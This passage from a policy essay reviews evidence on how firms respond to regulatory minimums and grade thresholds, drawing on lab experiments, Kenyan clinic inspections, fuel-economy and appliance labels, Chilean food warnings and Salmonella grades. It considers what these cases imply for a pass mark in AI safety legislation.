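Even a one-sided minimum made principals worse off only when it was too low to get much out of the least generous agents and agents were giving a lot voluntarily. Among pairs without an agreement to pass on 40, the one-sided minimum raised the average transfer. A pass mark far below the leading AI developers' current practice would be closer to the harmful case, at least if those developers saw the rule as aimed at them.

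Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) tested whether agents react less negatively to a minimum they consider legitimate. In some versions of their experiment, the minimum might apply to a computer player instead of a real agent, so it was not aimed at one person. In others, it protected money the principal already held. Agents reacted less negatively in both cases. Schnedler and Vadovic's explanation is that agents infer what the principal expects from the minimum, and those who would feel guilty about disappointing the principal give roughly that much. A low minimum aimed at one agent reveals low expectations of that agent, whereas a general rule reveals less about what the principal expects of any individual.

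A law that applies to all AI developers is closer to these milder cases than to the original experiment. It doesn't single out one company, and developers can argue their case while lawmakers draft the law. It also protects the public from harm, much as some of Schnedler and Vadovic's minimums protected what the principal already had. The resemblance is incomplete because legislators do not bind themselves when they regulate developers, and developers cannot veto the law. California's fuller duties apply only to large frontier developers, a group small enough that its members could still feel singled out.

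A general rule could also discourage extra effort by suggesting that most people behave selfishly. In a model by Dirk Sliwka that Kessler and Leider describe, some agents don't know whether most people do. The principal who sets the minimum knows more about this, so these agents take a minimum as evidence that most people behave selfishly, and then behave more selfishly themselves. A regulator that had examined every developer's safeguards could send such a signal by setting a low pass mark, but a legislature that knew less than the developers about industry practice would reveal little by setting one.

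### Safety inspections in Kenyan clinics

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) describes a trial in which the Kenyan government introduced minimum safety standards for health facilities in some local markets and not in others. Unlike players in laboratory experiments, these facilities have rivals, customers and inspectors.

The trial covered 1,348 public and private facilities in three counties. The researchers grouped them into 273 markets, most of them areas within about 4 kilometres of a central point, and randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. Facilities in 90 markets received inspections. In another 96, inspectors also posted a scorecard with a letter grade from A to D. The remaining 87 markets kept the old system, under which inspectors visited only about 4 percent of facilities a year. Assigning whole markets let the researchers measure how facilities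 responded to their rivals' improvements as well as to the inspectors.

Inspectors used a 471-item checklist covering areas such as waste disposal, equipment and record-keeping. They converted the results into a percentage score, which determined what happened next.

| Score | Consequence | Share of facilities before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Immediate closure | Almost none on score alone |
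| 11–40% | Three months to improve | 66% |
| 41–60% | Six months to improve | 31% |
| 61–75% | Another inspection after a year | 3% |
| Above 75% | Another inspection after two years | Under 1% |

Facilities scoring 60 percent or less were supposed to close if they had not reached a higher band by the third inspection, but enforcement was slower and weaker. Only 6 percent of facilities in the inspected markets completed all three inspections during the 13-month programme. Closures usually resulted from a missing licence and took an average of 70 days to carry out.

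The researchers measured every facility themselves three to eight months after the inspections ended. Facilities in the uninspected markets scored 35.5 percent on average, and those in the inspected markets scored 5.2 percentage points higher. Private facilities gained 6.3 points and public ones 2.8. Scores in the uninspected markets had not changed since before the trial.

Patients did not lose access to care. The total number of visits did not change significantly, and the mix of richer and poorer patients stayed about the same. Public facilities saw 19 percent more patients a day. The average facility's charge per visit rose by 24 percent, but the average patient paid little more, which suggests the increases were mainly at facilities with few patients.

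Private facilities without a licence were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have shut by the end of the trial. The government closed 24 percent of private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, though many reopened, often still without a licence. Bedoya and colleagues calculate that 87 percent of the gain in safety scores for the average patient came from facilities that improved, and only 5 percent from worse ones closing.

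#### Whether facilities did only what they had to

The checklist made minimal compliance easy, because posting a printed page of instructions earned as much credit as installing an expensive waste system. Completing all the cheapest items would have raised facilities' scores by 34 points, enough to take the average facility past 60 percent and out of danger of closure. But compliance with the cheapest items rose by only 3.4 points, compared with 7.4 for medium-cost items and 6.3 for the most expensive ones.

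Facilities didn't noticeably bunch just above 40 percent either, although reaching that level would have doubled their time to improve. The statistical test could have missed a small cluster, but the lack of noticeable bunching and the spending on costly items together make it unlikely that most facilities were looking for the cheapest way into the next band.

It is harder to rule out that providers passed the inspection without delivering the quality it was meant to measure. An earlier consulting programme in Kenya improved private clinics' facilities and equipment, but the quality of their medical care fell. Bedoya and colleagues therefore checked aspects of care that the inspection did not score. They observed 19,178 interactions between staff and patients, interviewed 11,098 patients as they left, and collected information on 7,663 staff. They found no significant decline in the unscored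 aspects of care.

The researchers also found no reliable rise in overall compliance with infection-control practices. Before the trial, staff followed hand-hygiene rules on only 2 percent of the occasions when they applied. Facilities bought better equipment and supplies, but the researchers could not show that staff worked more safely with them. The researchers had no data on infections or deaths, so it is unknown whether the higher scores made patients healthier.

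#### What happened at the top

The better facilities improved at least as much as the worse ones. The gap in scores between inspected and uninspected markets was wider near the top of the range than near the bottom, especially in markets with many facilities. Facilities that had scored above 40 percent before the trial gained about 6 points, and those above 50 percent gained 6.9. The government closed only five of the facilities above 40 percent and three of those above 50 percent, so they faced little practical risk of closure.

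This is good evidence against the idea that a minimum standard motivates only the weakest firms, but poor evidence about whether firms that already exceed a standard fall back to it, because almost none of the facilities had exceeded this one. Facilities scoring between 41 and 60 percent still had formal orders to improve, and only about 30 of the 1,027 facilities the researchers surveyed before the trial scored above 60.

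Bedoya and colleagues think competition is a likely reason for the gains at the top, because better facilities would improve to stay ahead, as in Ronnen's model. Some of the trial's findings fit this. Before the trial, private facilities with higher scores charged more, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as patients' wealth and health. Private facilities also improved more in markets with more public facilities.

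But Bedoya and colleagues did not design the trial to test this explanation, and they consider others. Managers may have believed that the government would close far more facilities than it did. Inspectors' advice may have helped, particularly where staff already cared about safety. Public facilities also improved, although administrators set their prices, so the facilities could not charge more for better care.

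Programmes that offered advice without the threat of sanctions seem to have achieved less than the Kenyan inspections. A mentoring programme for private facilities in Tanzania raised scores by 4.4 points and cost more than $8,000 per facility. Comparable facilities in the Kenyan trial gained 8.8 points, and the researchers estimate that a larger version of the inspections would cost about $300 per facility. A similar mentoring programme in Nigerian public clinics had no measurable effect after a year. The programmes and countries differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the prospect of sanctions mattered.

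The letter grades made no detectable difference. Facilities with a posted scorecard gained 4.9 points and those with inspections alone gained 5.4, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Few patients noticed the scorecards, so the trial is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a label that buyers used.

### From students and clinics to AI companies

In the laboratory games, goodwill toward a stranger was an agent's main reason to exceed the minimum. Each agent met a different partner every round or played only once, so agents had no reputation to protect, and they faced no risk of a lawsuit. The games are therefore useful for isolating how an imposed minimum affects motivation, but they can't show how large that effect would be in a company that also has to consider its customers and legal risk. The stakes were also small. In Kessler and Leider's game, transferring 40 units cost the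 agent two dollars.

A legal minimum might make an AI company's staff feel distrusted, although the company itself has no feelings. If safety researchers work long hours because they believe the decision is theirs, the minimum could discourage them. It could also help them by giving them a requirement to cite when a manager wants to skip a test. None of the laboratory studies included an organization in which people argue over how much to spend on safety, so the studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

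The Kenyan facilities had real costs and something to lose, but most were small. Private ones saw an average of 11 patients a day before the trial, and some had only one room. An owner who treats patients and also pays for the equipment may respond to an inspection differently from a large company's compliance department. Patients could also see some of what the inspectors checked, such as whether a nurse used a new needle. Users of an AI model usually can't see whether its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities, so the competition that may have raised standards in Kenya could be weaker among AI developers.

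The experiments also set their minimums at very different levels. Kessler and Leider required 4 units from agents who were often giving close to 30, and in the one-sided game many of them cut back. The Kenyan government required facilities to score more than 60 percent to be safe from closure, when the average was 36 percent, and facilities improved across the range. A threshold set above what any AI developer now does would resemble the Kenyan standard, and no developer could reduce its effort and still meet it. The worry that strong developers would cut back applies to a lower threshold, and the evidence that people do so in that situation comes from students playing for small sums.

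## Fuel-economy and energy-efficiency rules

Carmakers and appliance makers resemble AI companies more closely than students or small clinics do, because they are large and their engineers can tune a product to a test. Governments have also set thresholds for their products since the late 1970s and recorded each model's score, so economists can count how many models fall on either side of a threshold.

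### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, a researcher sorts products into narrow bins by test score and counts the products in each bin. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the threshold, and uses the curve to predict how many products those bins would hold without the rule. The excess is the actual count minus the prediction. Finally, the researcher works out where the extra products came from, since they must be missing from other bins.

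Suppose a safety test has a pass mark of 60, and the curve predicts 100 products in every five-point bin.

| Score | Predicted by the curve | Excess filled from below | Excess filled from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 55–59 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 60–64 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| 65–69 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 70–74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The excess at the pass mark is 60 products in both cases. The average score rose by 0.6 points if those products improved to reach the mark, and fell by 0.6 points if they got worse and dropped to it.

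Real gaps are often harder to see than the ones in the table, because the missing products may come from a wide range of scores. Researchers then have to assume which direction products moved or follow individual products over time. The method also misses changes that affect the whole market. If a rule led every firm to improve by the same amount, the fitted curve would move with the products and no excess would appear at the line.

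### Car taxes and rounded labels in North America

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, enacted in 1978, applies to new cars with poor fuel economy. Since 1991, cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more have been exempt, and the tax on other cars has ranged from $1,000 to $7,700, increasing in steps as fuel economy falls. For example, the tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4.

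In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) examined taxed models from 1991 to 2009 and found 150 with ratings ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 with ratings ending in .4. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, and cars efficient enough to avoid it showed no such pattern.

The bunching was greatest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax disappears. Among cars within one mile per gallon of that threshold, 57 percent would have been above it if the distribution were smooth, but 82 percent were. If all the extra cars came from just below, carmakers had moved nearly three-fifths of the cars that would have fallen short. Crossing this threshold saved $1,000, more than crossing most of the others. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that carmakers also wanted to avoid having a car officially labeled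 a gas guzzler.

Carmakers choose a car's engine, weight and shape years before the official test. Once they have tested a prototype and know how close it is to a step, they can still make small changes, such as swapping in lighter parts, reprogramming when the car changes gear, using low-friction lubricants, modifying the tires, or fitting spoilers and smooth underbody panels. Carmakers are reluctant to discuss this, but former industry staff and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Sallee and Slemrod that carmakers do make such changes.

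Carmakers gain less from repeating a test until the car does well, because US rules require them to report every valid test and average the results. A rule on AI evaluations would need a similar requirement to stop developers from submitting only their best run.

Most of these changes save some fuel on the road as well as in the test. A possible exception is a device that makes a manual car shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Car enthusiasts widely believe that carmakers install it to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits that they say disable it. An owner who disables it loses the saving that counted toward the car's rating.

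Cars improved at the steps below 22.5, but only slightly. Fewer taxed cars than expected had ratings ending in .3 and .4, just below each step, and there was no matching shortage just above, so the excess came from cars that would otherwise have had lower ratings. The size of the shortage implies that about 4 percent of taxed models crossed a step because of late changes, probably by gaining 0.1 or 0.2 miles per gallon. The average gain across all taxed models was less than 0.01 miles per gallon.

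Sallee and Slemrod argue that the steps also misdirect effort. If crossing a step saves $800, improving a car that is 0.1 miles per gallon short of it saves the equivalent of $8,000 per mile per gallon, while a further small improvement to a car that has just crossed saves nothing. They assume that each extra mile per gallon is worth $800 to society and calculate that the late changes cost $10.50 more per car than they were worth. A smoothly rising tax would have produced a net benefit of $2.70 per car.

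#### The same models a year apart

Canada provides better evidence of direction because Sallee and Slemrod could follow individual car models. In March 2007, the government introduced rebates of up to $2,000 for efficient vehicles and taxes of up to $4,000 for inefficient ones. The programme seems to have surprised carmakers, who had already designed their 2007 models but could still adjust the 2008 versions.

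Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Only 46 moved to a different tax or rebate bracket, but 41 moved to a better one. Among models within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better bracket, about 28 percent improved by at least that much, compared with about 14 percent of other models. Of the models close to a better bracket whose fuel economy carmakers changed, 26 ended up just inside it and only three just short.

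These comparisons can show weak car models improving to meet a threshold, but they are not a good test of whether strong models get worse until they only just meet it. A car that slipped from the middle of its bracket to the edge would have kept the same tax or rebate and would not appear among the 46. The programme also gave carmakers no new reason to let a car get worse.

#### Leaving the category

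Some carmakers may have avoided the US tax by making vehicles that counted as light trucks, a category that includes vans and sport-utility vehicles. Around 1985, as the tax began to reach cars rated at about 20 miles per gallon, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 fell sharply, while the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. In an earlier paper, Sallee interpreted this as evidence that carmakers had designed vehicles to qualify as trucks, although buyers' growing taste for minivans probably contributed too.

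Redesigning a car as a truck keeps it outside the taxed category, which could matter more than the bunching. The redesigned vehicle avoids the tax without having to become more efficient, whereas a car that gains 0.1 miles per gallon to cross a step burns slightly less fuel. The redesigned vehicle also no longer appears in the count of taxed cars.

#### Rounding on the window sticker

Every new vehicle sold in the United States carries a label with its city and highway fuel economy, rounded to whole numbers. A car that scores 29.49 gets a 29, and one that scores 29.50 gets a 30. Sallee and Slemrod found bunching just above the rounding cutoffs too, even though no tax depended on the label. Of 1,382 city ratings within about a tenth of a mile per gallon of a cutoff, 742 were just above it, compared with about 691 expected. For Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, the share just above was 64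 percent.

Fuel-economy labels round mileage to the nearest whole number. If buyers see only "30", a carmaker could let a car slip from 29.9 to 29.5 miles per gallon without losing sales. Comparing the number of cars just above and just below the rounding point can't distinguish such a car from one that improved from 29.4, so part of the excess just above that point could come from cars that got worse. But the rating changes with every mile per gallon, so no car could slip very far without its rating dropping. A label showing only that an AI model had passed would put no such limit on how far a strong developer could fall toward the pass mark.

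### Adding weight to get an easier target in Japan and China

Japan's fuel-economy standard lowers a car's target in steps as its weight rises. Until the government announced a new schedule in 2009, a car weighing just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. A company's cars have to meet their targets on average, so the company can comply by making its cars more efficient or by making some of them heavier.

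Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied the new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They grouped the cars by weight into 10-kilogram bins and found large peaks exactly at the weights where the fuel-economy target became easier. The table gives their results for five of these weights under the older schedule, with the counts calculated from their estimates of the excess.

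| Weight threshold (kg) | Target just below and at the threshold (km per litre) | Cars predicted at the threshold | Actual number | Estimated average weight added (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 17.9 and 16 | 62 | 149 | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16 and 13 | 111 | 275 | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13 and 10.5 | 104 | 389 | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 and 8.9 | 57 | 201 | 129 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 17 | 144 | 121 |

They estimate that carmakers added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 percent of the vehicles on the market, making those vehicles about a tenth heavier.

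For these estimates, Ito and Sallee assume that all the extra cars had originally been lighter, because a car gets an easier target only by becoming heavier. There were 285 extra cars at 1,520 kilograms. If they came evenly from the 24 bins between that threshold and the one below it, each bin would have lost only about 12 cars out of roughly 100, a gap that is hard to see.

The assumption is reasonable, and events after 2009 support it. When the new schedule changed the weight thresholds, the peaks moved to the new ones. The government also began to offer buyers about $1,000 for any model that met the new standard early, or $700 for very small vehicles known as kei cars. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models on sale in both 2008 and 2012. Most of the ordinary cars that newly qualified had become both more efficient and heavier.

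Most of the kei cars that qualified became more efficient and slightly lighter. The target barely changes with weight in their range, so carmakers had little to gain from making them heavier. Ito and Sallee caution that kei car buyers may also care more about fuel economy than other buyers do, but the contrast with other cars fits the idea that the slope of the target encouraged carmakers to add weight.

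The excess on the weight scale, then, came from cars that would otherwise have been lighter. Moving up this scale was not an improvement, because extra weight makes a car burn more fuel and makes it more dangerous to people outside it. In a rough calculation, Ito and Sallee estimate that the added weight causes 103 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's 5 million new cars. In studies of this kind, a researcher has to ask both which way products moved along the scale and whether the scale measures the quality that the rule was meant to improve.

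There was still a reason to vary the target, because a single target for every car would require very large improvements from some cars and almost none from others. Ito and Sallee simulated a rule that required each car to meet Japan's new weight-based target. In the simulation, average fuel consumption fell by about 10 percent, while average weight rose by 33 kilograms. The added weight accounted for about 30 percent of the rule's cost to carmakers and buyers. The rule was more efficient than a single target that every car had to meet, but less efficient than a single target with trading, under which carmakers that beat the target could sell credits to those that missed it.

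Japan also bases each weight class's target on the most efficient conventional car on sale in that class, plus a percentage improvement. The maker of that car might therefore delay efficiency improvements to avoid a harder target, or introduce them if the harder target would hurt its rivals more. Counting cars at weight thresholds can't show whether either happened.

China used a similar schedule, and Wu, Zhang and Liao (2024), in *Fuel economy standards*, found a similar response. They report excess bunching for about 10 percent of local brands' models and 16 percent of their sales. Imported cars and those made by joint ventures with foreign companies bunched less. Wu and colleagues also find that the rule distorted how carmakers invested in fuel-saving technology.

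In 2021, China replaced the steps with a straight line, which Wu and colleagues expect to reduce manipulation. A carmaker can no longer get a much easier target by adding a few kilograms. But if the line still gives heavier cars easier targets, each added kilogram helps a little, and carmakers could keep adding weight without producing peaks that researchers can count.

An AI law could create a similar incentive if it set a lower pass mark for some models, such as those intended for research, than for models intended for the public. A developer might then change how it described a model instead of making it safer. Changing a description would cost much less than adding 110 kilograms to a car.

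### Refrigerators and the Energy Star label

US federal law sets a maximum electricity use for each type and size of refrigerator, and manufacturers may not sell models that exceed it. Models that use less than the maximum by a set percentage can carry the voluntary Energy Star label, which the EPA manages. To qualify, a refrigerator had to use 10 percent less than the legal maximum before 2004, 15 percent less from 2004, and 20 percent less from April 2008.

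*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that most refrigerators on sale between 2003 and 2011 either just met the federal minimum standard or just qualified for Energy Star. Over time, fewer models just met the minimum and more just qualified for Energy Star. If firms had simply converged on the legal minimum, the opposite would have happened.

Each manufacturer tended to sell refrigerators from both peaks, probably to appeal to different buyers, so the peaks did not separate careless companies from careful ones. A company can therefore comply minimally with one product and exceed the legal minimum with another. An AI developer might likewise spend more on safeguards for a model it sells to hospitals than for a cheap model it sells to everyone.

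#### What the label was worth

Houde's earlier research divides refrigerator buyers into three groups. Some use the detailed energy-cost label that the law requires, others look only for Energy Star, and many ignore energy use altogether. Buyers in the Energy Star group will pay far more for the label than they are likely to save on electricity, so manufacturers have a strong reason to meet the Energy Star threshold exactly.

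Two of Houde's three estimates of the label's value come from models that lost it. When the requirement became stricter in April 2008, 1,193 refrigerator models at one large retailer lost the label without any physical change, and their prices fell relative to those of other models. In January 2010, the EPA and the Department of Energy withdrew the label from 21 models whose makers had understated their energy use. The manufacturers' suggested prices for these models fell by about 6 percent, but the prices shoppers paid fell by less, and only briefly.

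Houde also compared 50 pairs of refrigerators that looked identical to buyers but differed in energy use, and sometimes in whether they had the Energy Star label. The three comparisons suggest that the label raised prices by 1 to 6 percent. The 2010 estimate may be a little high, because the correction also raised the energy use listed on the models' detailed labels.

#### Few models above the Energy Star line

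Few refrigerators were much more efficient than Energy Star required, except when the EPA had announced a stricter requirement. The agency usually gave a year's notice, and during that year manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement. This suggests that many manufacturers could have made more efficient refrigerators earlier but had too little reason to.

Houde argues that a coarse label can crowd out very efficient models when enough buyers rely on it, much as the label in the notch example led strong firms to cut quality. Another possible explanation Houde mentions is that manufacturers held back new technology so that the EPA would set an easier requirement next time.

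The evidence that the Energy Star label crowded out more efficient refrigerators is suggestive at best. The label already existed when Houde's data begin, so the data can't show whether any manufacturer made a refrigerator less efficient than it had planned. Very efficient models might have been rare even without the label because they were expensive. The cluster of models at the Energy Star threshold grew while the cluster at the legal minimum shrank, which suggests that many of the extra models at the threshold would otherwise have been less efficient, but some could otherwise have been more efficient.

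Houde also simulated the market with a licensing fee for using the label. In the simulation, buyers paid almost the whole fee through higher prices, and manufacturers' profits barely changed. Houde ran the simulation to help decide who should fund the programme, so it doesn't show how efficient refrigerators would have been without the label.

Air conditioners followed much the same pattern as refrigerators, but dishwashers were more scattered around the Energy Star line, and many clothes washers exceeded it in later years. Dishwashers and clothes washers have to meet requirements for water as well as energy, and Houde suggests that designers find it harder to place a product exactly on a line when they have to balance two measures. AI developers might likewise find it harder to meet a threshold exactly if the evaluation combined several measures, though they would still know which measures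 they were failing.

### Washing machines in the European Union

The European Union's energy label sorts appliances into several classes rather than only marking them as passing. Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, found that washing machine sales were strongly concentrated around the class thresholds. Some of the change was a local shift within existing market segments, but a new segment also built up at the threshold for the highest class.

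In this case the direction is fairly clear, because the segment at the highest threshold was new. Manufacturers can't have filled it just by making better machines worse, so they must have introduced more efficient ones. Technology would probably have improved without the label, but general progress alone doesn't explain why sales clustered at the thresholds.

European manufacturers aimed at thresholds, including the one for the highest label class, which the law did not require any machine to reach. The label gave them a reason to aim that high, since buyers could tell a top-class machine from one that was merely legal. This incentive is missing from the simple prediction that firms will gather at the legal minimum because anything more costs money. Sales can bunch at a threshold because companies design machines to reach it or because shoppers choose the machines that do, and Kesselring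 finds that both manufacturers and buyers contributed to the change.

Unlike Houde, Kesselring found no sign that buyers paid extra for a better class and argues that competition kept prices down. Manufacturers may have needed the top class just to keep their customers. If large customers compared AI developers by safety grade, a developer could have the same reason to seek the highest grade even if it couldn't charge more for it.

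Results for other European appliances also suggest improvement. Schleich, Durand and Brugger studied refrigerators and fridge-freezers in eight countries from 2007 to 2017. They estimate that stricter legal minimums and new label classes together raised the market share of models rated A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points. The two changes took effect at about the same time, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the minimums.

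A label with several classes stops encouraging improvement once most products reach the top class. More than 80 percent of the washing machines sold in Europe in 2004 were already in class A, then the highest (Michel, Josephy et al., 2015). The EU added A+, A++ and A+++ in 2010, which gave manufacturers something new to aim for. It replaced the scale for washing machines and several other products starting in March 2021 (Doganoglu et al., 2025). A government that graded AI models would probably have to revise its classes much more often.

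Machines in a better class also did not always use less electricity. The label rated energy use relative to capacity, and Topten (2015), which tracks efficient appliances, found that machines in the better classes were larger. It concluded that a high rating had come to indicate large capacity more than low energy consumption. A household that bought a bigger, better-rated machine and ran it half full might have saved little or no energy, so the move into the top class overstates how much energy the new machines saved.

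## Warning labels, inspection grades and seller badges

Appliance makers want the Energy Star label, so they bring their products up to its threshold. Governments also use labels that companies want to avoid, such as a warning on a cereal packet or a place on a public list of chicken plants with too much Salmonella. A wanted label can become harder to earn. In 2009, for example, eBay replaced its badge for good sellers with a stricter one.

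### Chile's warnings on packaged food

Since June 2016, Chilean law has required food companies to print a warning on the front of packaged products with too much sugar, sodium, saturated fat or energy. For solid foods, the first thresholds were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. A cereal with 23 grams of sugar carries the same "high in sugar" warning as one with 40. Companies also may not sell products with a warning in schools or advertise them to children under 14, which gives them another reason to avoid the warning.

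Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied 94 breakfast cereals using purchase records from Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Sales of cereals with a warning fell by about 26 percent relative to sales of cereals without one. Sales fell most, by about 40 percent, for cereals that shoppers had wrongly believed were low in calories. Cereals that shoppers already thought of as fattening lost some sales at first but recovered within about six months.

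Cereal makers responded by changing their recipes. The researchers compared nutrition tables from before the law with tables from 2018.

| Threshold per 100 g | Cereals above it in 2016 | Of those, below it by 2018 | Of those, only just below it | Market average, 2016 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 kcal | 55 | 13 | 8 | 383.6 and 372.8 kcal |
| 22.5 g of sugar | 27 | 9 | 6 | 21.5 and 19.1 g |

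Most of the cereals that avoided a warning label ended up just below the threshold, so their makers did little more than they had to. But the changes still did some good, because these cereals had started above the threshold. Those that stopped just below the sugar threshold had lost an average of 8.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams, a far bigger change than the tenth of a mile per gallon that took some American cars over a tax step.

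Makers of low-sugar cereals could have added sugar up to the threshold without getting a warning label. If any did, cuts in other cereals outweighed the additions, since the market average fell. The labels gave these makers little new reason to add sugar. In the notch example, strong firms cut quality because a coarse label replaced a finer reward for it, but Chilean shoppers had probably given cereal makers little reward for cutting calories even before the labels. In a survey the researchers ran in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, people's guesses about a cereal's calories were only weakly related to the true figure.

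*Beyond Consumer Switching* (Alé-Chilet and Moshary, 2022) also found Chilean cereals bunched just below the thresholds and concluded that the new recipes reinforced the law's purpose, particularly by lowering calories. According to the trade magazine Food Processing, the researchers put the combined effect of the changes at 17 fewer calories and 1.3 grams less sugar per serving. Nestlé, for example, introduced a version of its top-selling Chocapic with fewer calories and less sugar.

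It is less certain that the new cereals are healthier. Barahona and colleagues found ingredient lists for 17 of the 20 cereals whose recipes changed. Almost half now contained the sweetener maltitol, about a third stevia and somewhat fewer sucralose. Managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers they wanted customers to notice no difference. Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion* points out that the health effects of these substitutes are unclear. If they prove harmful, some cereals will have passed a test meant to measure healthiness without being healthy.

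#### Who gained from the new recipes

Barahona and colleagues simulated the cereal market to separate the effects of shoppers' choices from those of companies' responses. They measured the benefit to shoppers in dollars, counting health, price and taste. If companies had changed nothing, the warnings would have been worth 27 cents a year to the average shopper, or 1.1 percent of spending on cereal. Letting companies change their prices reduced this to 25 cents. Letting them change their recipes too raised it to 46 cents, or 1.8 percent of spending, even though the new recipes cost more to make. The companies' efforts to escape the label therefore made the policy about 70 percent more valuable than it would have been if only shoppers had responded.

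The simulation also shows a drawback of the coarse label. As more cereals moved to just under 22.5 grams, the average cereal without a sugar warning became more sugary. This outweighed the benefit of the recipe changes, so the changes in sugar intake left shoppers slightly worse off. The overall gain came from lower calories. The warnings gave shoppers only 8 percent of the benefit they would have had from knowing every cereal's exact contents.

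#### Where to put the line

The best threshold depends on whether companies can respond to it. Barahona and colleagues compared the two cases in a simpler version of the model that considers only sugar. When recipes were fixed, the best threshold was 16.5 grams, which did the most to help shoppers tell sugary cereals from the rest. When companies could change their recipes, the best threshold was 8.5 grams. Lowering the threshold from 16.5 to 8.5 grams raised the benefit to shoppers by 20 percent and cut sugar intake by a further 38 percent.

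A company that changes a recipe to avoid a warning label usually changes it only enough to meet the threshold, so a lower threshold makes each change larger. But fewer products can meet a lower threshold, and below 8.5 grams this loss outweighs the gain. The exact figure depends on generous assumptions, including that sweeteners are harmless and that new recipes taste the same. Still, a regulator that chose an AI pass mark only to separate safer current models from riskier ones could set it too low to get the most improvement from developers.

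#### Yogurts and cookies

The same thresholds had very different effects on different foods. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the products above the sugar threshold, companies brought nearly all the yogurts below it but fewer than 10 percent of the cookies. One reason was that removing sugar costs more in cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace sugar in yogurt, but sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. Another reason was how far products were from the threshold. In categories where products were further above it on average, a smaller share of them crossed it.

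Chile tightened the thresholds in 2018 and again in 2019. By 2021, companies had reformulated most drinks again, and these bunched at the new threshold, while most solid foods other than yogurt had changed much less. The government had announced all three stages at the outset, so companies had less reason to hold back improvements in the hope of an easier standard later, as refrigerator makers may have done under Energy Star. Some soft drinks never changed, probably because their makers already sold a sugar-free version, such as Diet Coke, that could avoid the warning.

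Barahona and colleagues also checked whether companies had cut one nutrient while raising others that were below their thresholds. They found little sign of this, and new recipes usually improved several nutrients at once. Across all food, shoppers bought 9 percent less sugar and 6 percent fewer calories per dollar after the warnings appeared. The law applied to every shop in the country, so the researchers had no unaffected market for comparison, and something else could have contributed to the fall. But the fall began when the labels arrived and lasted for the two years that the data cover.

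### Salmonella grades in American chicken plants

Cereal makers can measure sugar precisely and decide how much to add, but chicken processors have much less control over Salmonella, a group of bacteria that can spread between carcasses during slaughter and make people ill. *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* (Bovay, 2024) examines how American chicken plants responded when the US Department of Agriculture began to grade them on Salmonella.

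Inspectors tested one randomly chosen carcass a day from a plant until they had a sample set of 51. They then often waited about a year before starting another set there. From 2006, the number of positive tests in a set determined the plant's category.

| Period | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Plants named on a public website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 to March 2008 | 0–6 positives | 7–12 | 13 or more | None |
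| March 2008 to June 2011 | 0–6 | 7–12 | 13 or more | Categories 2 and 3 |
| July 2011 to May 2015 | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more | Category 3 only |

#### After a plant lost its grade

A plant could lose its chance at a grade long before its set was complete. One whose seventh positive came on the 20th day could no longer reach Category 1, even if the remaining 31 carcasses were all clean. From then on, it had less to gain from a clean carcass, unless it was at risk of falling into Category 3.

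To track these incentives, Bovay calculated each plant's leeway, the share of its remaining tests that could come back positive without the plant losing its grade. For example, a plant with 4 positives after 31 tests could have 2 more in its last 20 and still be in Category 1, so its leeway was 10 percent. A plant with leeway below zero had already lost the grade, and one with leeway of 100 percent or more was certain to keep it.

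The detailed estimates come from Bovay (2022), an earlier draft of *Shaming, stringency, and shirking*. While the grades were still private, a plant's chance of a positive test rose by about 6 percentage points once it could no longer qualify for Category 1. This result held up under different statistical methods, but a similar rise after plants missed Category 2 did not. Between 2006 and 2008, 10 extra points of leeway toward Category 1 were associated with a 3.4-point higher chance of a positive test, though Bovay cautions that this link may not be causal. Bovay had only test results and could not observe what happened inside the plants, so reduced effort is an inference.

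Once the government began naming plants, their results no longer worsened noticeably after they lost a grade. Bovay suggests that supermarkets and restaurant chains may have started asking the named plants for more detailed results, which would have given those plants a reason to keep trying. But after the rules changed in 2011, plants that could no longer avoid being named again did worse for the rest of the set, according to the published version.

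In 2015, the department replaced the sample sets with a continuous count over the previous 52 weeks, because officials recognised that plants could try harder during a set and relax for the rest of the year. A developer that has to pass a test only before release would face a similar temptation to relax afterwards.

#### What public naming achieved

In the six months before the department began naming plants in March 2008, 9.2 percent of tests were positive. Bovay estimates that the rate then dropped by 5.1 percentage points, or about 55 percent, based on fitting separate trends before and after naming began and measuring the gap between them at that date.

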